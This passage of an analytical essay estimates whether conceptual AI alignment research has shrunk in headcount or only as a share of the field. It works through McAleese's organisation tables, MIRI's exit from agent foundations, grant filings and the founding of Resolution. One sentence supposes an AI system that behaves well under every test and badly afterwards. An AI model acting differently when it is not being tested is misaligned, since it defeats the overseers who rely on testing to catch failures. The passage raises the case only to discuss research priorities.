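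Filings can also attribute research to the wrong organisation, because small projects often have no legal entity and a charity receives the money for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants for Wentworth and Lorell went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. MIRI received half of the 2025 grant for Eisenstat's programme and all of the 2026 grant, along with money for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI through surveys and forecasts. MIRI's return would give one total for these projects and its own staff, who now do much more than theory, so it wouldn't show how much went to conceptual research.

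Several entries in Gavin's list give the budget of the "whole org". Redwood's $5.3 million appears under two agendas, with about 10 FTEs in one and 2.5 in the other, so adding the entries would count its budget twice. The better method is to multiply each organisation's conceptual FTEs by the cost of a researcher-year there, and to use the filing only to check that the result doesn't exceed the budget.

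The two approaches can also check each other. The earlier simulation gave 29 to 50 FTEs for the 2025 theory agendas. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.9 million to $5.0 million, and more once company and government salaries are included. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.7 million for mainly theoretical work that year, between a third and three fifths of the cost at $100,000 each. That share is believable for a funder with an unusual interest in theory, provided the grants were for about one year. If grants from all funders added up to much less than the estimated cost of the people, some donors may be missing or the FTE estimate may be too high. If they added up to much more, the most likely explanations would be multi-year grants and programme budgets recorded as awards.

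## Testing whether the work shrank outright or only as a share

People who say that conceptual alignment research is declining may mean either of two things. Let $N_t$ be the number of conceptual FTEs in year $t$, and $F_t$ the number of FTEs in technical AI safety as a whole. An absolute decline between year 0 and year 1 means that

$$N_1<N_0$$

while a relative decline means that

$$\frac{N_1}{F_1}<\frac{N_0}{F_0}$$

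In a growing field an absolute decline always brings a relative one with it, but a relative decline can happen while the number rises. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted, and the number of theorists stays the same. Their share then halves in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.21}\approx 3.6\text{ years}$$

with nobody leaving. If the number of theorists grows by 10% a year instead, it doubles in about 7.3 years. The field quadruples in the same time, so the share still halves.

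The result also depends on which field the theorists are compared with. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, if the number of theorists stayed constant, it would halve relative to the number of capabilities workers in 2.1 to 2.6 years.

### The same table in 2023 and 2025

McAleese's table gives founding and closing years, so anyone can apply the four nested definitions to an earlier year. The table below applies them to 2023.

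| Definition | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in 2025 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations alone | 18 | 8 | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Adding other mainly theoretical work | 23 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Adding interdisciplinary, values, provable-safety and multi-agent groups | 44 | 38 | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Adding mathematical interpretability | 52 | 48 | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Whole field | 522 | 604 | | |

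Both the number and the share fall under every definition, but the absolute decline comes entirely from one row, MIRI, which has 10 FTEs and a closing year of 2024. Without that row, the two narrower totals stay at 8 and 13, and the two wider ones rise from 34 to 38 and from 42 to 48. The shares still fall, though only by about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

How much of the fall in share comes from growth elsewhere? Taking logarithms separates the two causes:

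$$\ln\frac{N_1/F_1}{N_0/F_0}=\ln\frac{N_1}{N_0}-\ln\frac{F_1}{F_0}$$

Under the agent foundations definition, growth in the rest of the field explains only about 15% of the fall in share, and MIRI's exit explains the rest. Under the widest definition, growth explains about 65% of the fall, so the main cause depends on which definition is used.

The newcomers were also less theoretical than the organisations already there. Organisations dated 2024 or 2025 have 107 FTEs in total. Only three of them, Simplex, ARIA and Softmax, fall within the widest definition of conceptual research, and together they have 6 FTEs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29.

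McAleese applies each organisation's present staff count to earlier years, so these comparisons show only which organisations opened and closed. At least one of the 2023 figures also looks wrong. The table gives Dovetail 5 FTEs in 2023, but Altair put the group at 2 for 2024. If Dovetail was no larger in 2023, the agent foundations total for that year was at most 15, and the fall was at most 7 instead of 10.

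### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI moved away from alignment research over several years, as its mission and strategy update describes (MIRI 2024). It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and in 2017 it turned to new research directions that involved much more engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had written that this second push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. For the next two years MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

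In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. According to its strategy update, it had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless governments gave the field more time, and the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could help with safety standards.

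MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) dates the start of the cuts to late 2020 and 2021, so a comparison that begins in 2023 misses some of them. Not all of the cuts were to conceptual work, since the programme that MIRI gave up on in 2020 was largely engineering. Only a dated staff list could show how much agent foundations research MIRI supported in 2020 and in 2023.

The last step came in 2024. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a new technical AI governance team and a growing communications staff. A later MIRI newsletter reported that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but no longer expected its kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as an independent group whose restricted donations MIRI would receive and administer,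 but decided against both.

The disagreement was over whether agent foundations research could produce results soon enough, not over its quality. The newsletter praised the research, and an employee, giving a personal opinion in a comment on the fundraiser by MIRI (2025), called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

"Closed" also overstates what happened to MIRI. In a reply to Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". McAleese also lists MIRI in his non-technical table, with 5 FTEs in advocacy.

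### Where its researchers went

According to the newsletter, the team left to continue its work independently. One member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no grant yet, but that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He planned to continue his work on tiling agents, and he set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

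Demski and his former colleague Sam Eisenstat were still on Arb Research's agent foundations list in 2025. MIRI later received grants on behalf of Eisenstat's research programme, an arrangement similar to the one it had turned down for the whole team.

By September 2026 three of the former colleagues were working for the same employer again. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the team's members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. The team plans to continue research in the spirit of the MIRI group, starting with what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and how to give game theory better foundations.

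A commenter on MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, but then decided that the team would be better off with its own institution, where it could raise money and choose its own agenda. He was already helping its members look for one. These three took about two years to get a shared institutional home, during which a count based on organisations would have missed them.

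### Adding people back

The correction for MIRI is simple arithmetic. If $M$ is the number of conceptual FTEs at MIRI in 2023, $k$ is the number that its former and remaining staff still supplied in 2025, and $E$ is the number at newly opened organisations, then the change in the total is

$$\Delta N=E+k-M$$

In McAleese's table, $M$ is 10 and $k$ is 0. $E$ is 0 under the two narrower definitions, 4 under the third and 6 under the widest. The MIRI group would have had to supply 10 FTEs in 2025 to keep the total level under either of the narrower definitions, 6 under the third, or 4 under the widest.

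We can name three people who carried on. Counting each as one FTE in 2025 is generous, since full-time work depends on funding. But the count leaves out any colleagues whose names are harder to find and the alignment work still going on inside MIRI.

Two further adjustments have opposite effects on the estimated change. The table lists 10 FTEs under miscellaneous technical research for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. FHI employed philosophers as well as technical researchers, so an estimator might count half of its FTEs as conceptual, which would add 5 to every 2023 total except agent foundations. UK AISI's debate theorists, whom Arb Research put at 5 to 10 FTEs in 2025, are counted in the institute's evaluations row. The table below treats them as new since 2023.

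| Definition | 2023 | 2023 with half of FHI | 2025 | 2025 with three from MIRI | 2025 with UK AISI's theorists too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations alone | 18 | 18 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Mainly theoretical | 23 | 28 | 13 | 16 | 21–26 |
| With the third group | 44 | 49 | 38 | 41 | 46–51 |
| With mathematical interpretability | 52 | 57 | 48 | 51 | 56–61 |

Adding the three MIRI researchers reduces the fall to 7, 7, 3 and 1 FTEs. A fall of 1 FTE out of 52 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these guesses. If the UK AISI theorists are added too, the two widest totals rise, unless half of FHI is counted in 2023, in which case they could rise or fall.

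Counting those theorists as new is questionable, though. Geoffrey Irving, who led much of the work, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and contributed to the theory of debate before he joined the institute. If he was doing such work at a company in 2023, he should be counted in both years. So should anyone who left FHI in 2024 and continued the work elsewhere.

Agent foundations is the only definition that shows a clear fall in every column, but that fall depends on two weak figures. If Dovetail had 2 FTEs in 2023 and MIRI's agent foundations staff came to 6 FTEs instead of 10, the 2023 total would be 11, the same as the 2025 total that includes the three MIRI researchers. MIRI had been supporting that programme on a smaller scale since 2021, so 6 is plausible, though undocumented.

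The relative decline is much more robust. When the three researchers are also added to the field's total, the share is lower in 2025 than in 2023 in nearly every version of the calculation. The only exceptions are at the top of the range in the last column, where the two widest definitions give the same share as in 2023 if FHI is counted as zero.

### Arrivals, and the choice of starting year

Of the 48 FTEs in the widest definition in 2025, 41 are at organisations that McAleese dates to 2022 or later, though these arrivals have had less attention than MIRI's exit. Only CORAL, the Alignment Research Center and Steven Byrnes have earlier start dates. The result therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2021 or 2023.

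| Definition | 2021 | 2025 | Share in 2021 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations alone | 12 | 8 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Mainly theoretical | 17 | 13 | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| With the third group | 17 | 38 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| With mathematical interpretability | 17 | 48 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Under the widest definition, the number nearly triples from 2021 and the share also rises. This overstates the growth, because several of the founding years are doubtful. The largest single item is the 8 FTEs in Vincent Conitzer's group, which is dated 2022, though his research on the subject probably didn't begin that year. Still, an estimate should report results from both 2021 and 2023, since the choice of start year can be used to show either growth from 2021 or decline from 2023.

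Other organizations have continued some of the research tradition that MIRI began. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents should reason when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world. MATS trainees had also contributed to this research. McAleese's table does not include the AFFINE network, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund began supporting in 2025.

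The new organizations in 2026 are larger. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus started Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gave the base amount as $108 million, with the rest dependent on hiring and computing needs. Resolution had nearly 30 staff by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Another new institute, RESI, whose founders include cryptographers, plans to define safety precisely, then design systems that provably meet the definition.

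If half of Resolution's staff did conceptual work, its target would amount to 20 to 40 conceptual FTEs, compared with 13 at all the mainly theoretical organisations in the 2025 table. But adding the midpoint of 30 to that table for 2026 would count some people twice. Timaeus has merged into Resolution, so its 8 FTEs would be double-counted. So would any UK AISI theorists who moved there, and the three people from MIRI if the estimator had already added them back. Resolution also hires engineers and experimenters. The number of people new to conceptual research could therefore be much smaller than the target suggests, and there seems to be no published list to check it against.

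### Whether experiments crowded out theory

adamShimi's complaint that applied research had dwarfed conceptual work has found support since 2021. MIRI's strategy update described the field as mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They thought that someone could join a company on the promise of pursuing a different approach and still get drawn into more urgent work.

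These people are informed, and several have worked inside the companies they describe, but they were also raising money for an alternative. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, refers to Resolution's "under-resourced research bets", and Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Irving, calls the bets neglected. Both repeat much the same assessment without adding their own count.

Crowding out means that experiments took people or money that would otherwise have gone to theory, which a falling share alone doesn't show. People who think this happened could point to Demski, a well-known theorist who had no grant several weeks after losing his job, or to theorists who switched to experiments because no one would pay for anything else. *Why I funded PIBBSS* presents a funder's version of the worry and explains a $25,000 grant to an organisation that supports "blue sky" research, which has a low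 chance of succeeding but might be critical if alignment turns out to be unusually hard.

The grant lists suggest that funders did not abandon the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for conceptual groups roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Funders don't appear to have caused MIRI's exit either. Its own leaders decided to stop supporting the team because of how fast they expected AI to progress, not because experimenters were competing for money or staff. Conceptual work might still have been crowded out inside companies, but nobody has published a breakdown of company safety staff by type of work for any year.

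Others think the shift to experiments was sound. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, since each new model improves only gradually on the last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise argues that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

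MIRI's leaders drew a similar practical conclusion from nearly the opposite belief, that alignment is so hard that theorists won't finish in time. Gillen, who leads a team of theorists, holds a milder version of this view. He expects agent foundations and most other safety research to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks slowing AI development above technical work. So researchers can leave theory because they think it unnecessary or because they think it too slow. The count falls by the same amount either way, and we can't use it to judge which group is right. The optimists' argument is weakest where a system behaves well under every test and badly afterwards, since nobody can learn from a failure that they don't survive or don't notice. Conceptual researchers mostly worry about this case.

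A third reply is that conceptual work moved into companies and universities, where the usual lists miss it. This has some merit. DeepMind has a causal incentives group, Anthropic has philosophers, and Resolution acknowledges in its grant announcement that universities and small nonprofits are doing a lot of relevant theory.

To offset MIRI's 10 FTEs, though, companies and universities would need to have gained 10 since 2023. The causal group already had 4 to 8 researchers that year, so it adds little to any gain. A few philosophers at companies would add two or three FTEs at most. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, but it doesn't count theorists separately. There is no dated count for universities.

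The moves we can trace by name often went the other way. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Irving left a government institute for a nonprofit. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, did join an institution outside the usual lists, but MIRI's newsletter reports that he joined as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which isn't a theoretical research post. These few prominent people are a poor sample of the field, but their moves don't support the idea of a large hidden migration.

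One commenter on the strategy update predicted that MIRI's decision would achieve little politically and would also put people off technical research. Consistent with this, the table contains no new agent foundations organisation dated 2024 or 2025. But it also lacks AFFINE, and such tables miss young groups most often, so this is weak evidence that MIRI discouraged anyone.

### Capacity and headcount

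A field with the same number of FTEs can become better or worse at producing results, partly because its researchers' level of experience can change. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and that they may worsen the shortage by hiring from the same small pool. They don't plan to take on anyone who still needs a lot of mentoring. Gillen's team will also recruit experienced researchers before interns and junior staff. In a field this small, replacing someone who has worked on tiling for ten years with a new graduate keeps the FTE count the same but probably loses most of what made the position useful. Concentrating experienced people in one place might speed up their research, as Resolution hopes, but also leave fewer of them to train successors elsewhere.

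The length of funding also affects how much research gets done. Demski wrote that he spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that ended in his team's removal, and then on looking for grants and jobs. If "much" means half, he lost three months and did 0.75 FTE of research that year, even if he worked full time throughout. A researcher on one-year grants who spends two months of every year applying for the next one loses a sixth of the year. Ten researchers with five-year positions would do more research than ten on short grants, but an FTE total based on employment would count both groups the same.

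MIRI gave its staff freedom from publication deadlines, along with a good deal of secrecy. The freedom matters because people who study definitions may need a long time before they have anything to publish, and Gillen thinks that researchers who aren't motivated by curiosity easily slip away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. Demski's impression was that secrecy slowed the research significantly because nobody outside could respond to it, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to work more openly after he left. The team may therefore have lost time but gained useful criticism by moving from a protected post to an insecure but public one, and I know of no measurement that shows which effect was larger.

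AI assistance could now change each theorist's output by more than any of these. Resolution's founders argued in June 2026 that automated alignment research may have become possible, citing AI's recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July they wrote that frontier systems can make nontrivial progress in theory. But they also point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at this than the best human researchers. This matters especially here because definitions are one of the main products of conceptual research. Gillen joined Resolution partly to try using AI for this research, and says it isn't clear how much it will help. Access may also be unequal, since developers might give their strongest models only to organisations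 with good security, which an independent theorist can't easily provide. For now, an estimator should report human FTEs as before and note which AI tools the researchers use, without multiplying the count by a guessed productivity factor.

### When to claim an absolute decline

An estimator should claim that the number of conceptual researchers has fallen only if four conditions hold.

- The definition is the same in both years, including the decisions on borderline groups.
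- The sources are the same, and the estimator has had equally long to find new organisations in each year.
- The ranges for the two years don't overlap.
- The estimator has traced the people who left by name.

The second condition matters because entries found late are missing from the latest year's count, which makes that year look too small. Researchers can correct for this by counting 2025 again in 2027, or by comparing each year's list as it stood a fixed time after that year ended.

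Requiring ranges that don't overlap is stricter than ordinary statistics would be. Suppose the estimates are 23 ± 6 and 13 ± 6. The ranges, 17 to 29 and 7 to 19, overlap slightly. If the errors are independent, however, the uncertainty in the difference is

$$\sqrt{6^2+6^2}\approx 8.5$$

and a fall of 10 ± 8.5 excludes zero. The stricter rule will therefore miss some real declines. It is still the better rule here, because the ranges are somebody's guesses and don't allow for people missing from the lists altogether.

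Tracing people is the most useful of the four, and it is quite feasible in a field this small. For each person on the earlier list, the estimator records whether they now do conceptual work elsewhere, have switched to experiments, have left alignment, or can't be found. Those who can't be found widen the range instead of counting as losses. Of the 10 FTEs that McAleese assigned to MIRI, three correspond to people known to have continued. The other seven could be people who stopped, carried on unnoticed, or never did conceptual work, so that row alone is consistent with a fall of anywhere from 0 to 7. Emailing a few former staff would probably narrow that range to one or two.

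By these conditions, the table does not establish an absolute decline between 2023 and 2025. It uses one definition for both years, but it has no ranges, newer groups had less time to be found, and no individuals were traced. The agenda totals from the Shallow Reviews don't establish a decline either, because their headings changed and their ranges overlap almost completely. Showing a relative decline takes less evidence, since growth in the rest of the field is enough to cause one, but the number of theorists and the field's total must come from the same kind of count.
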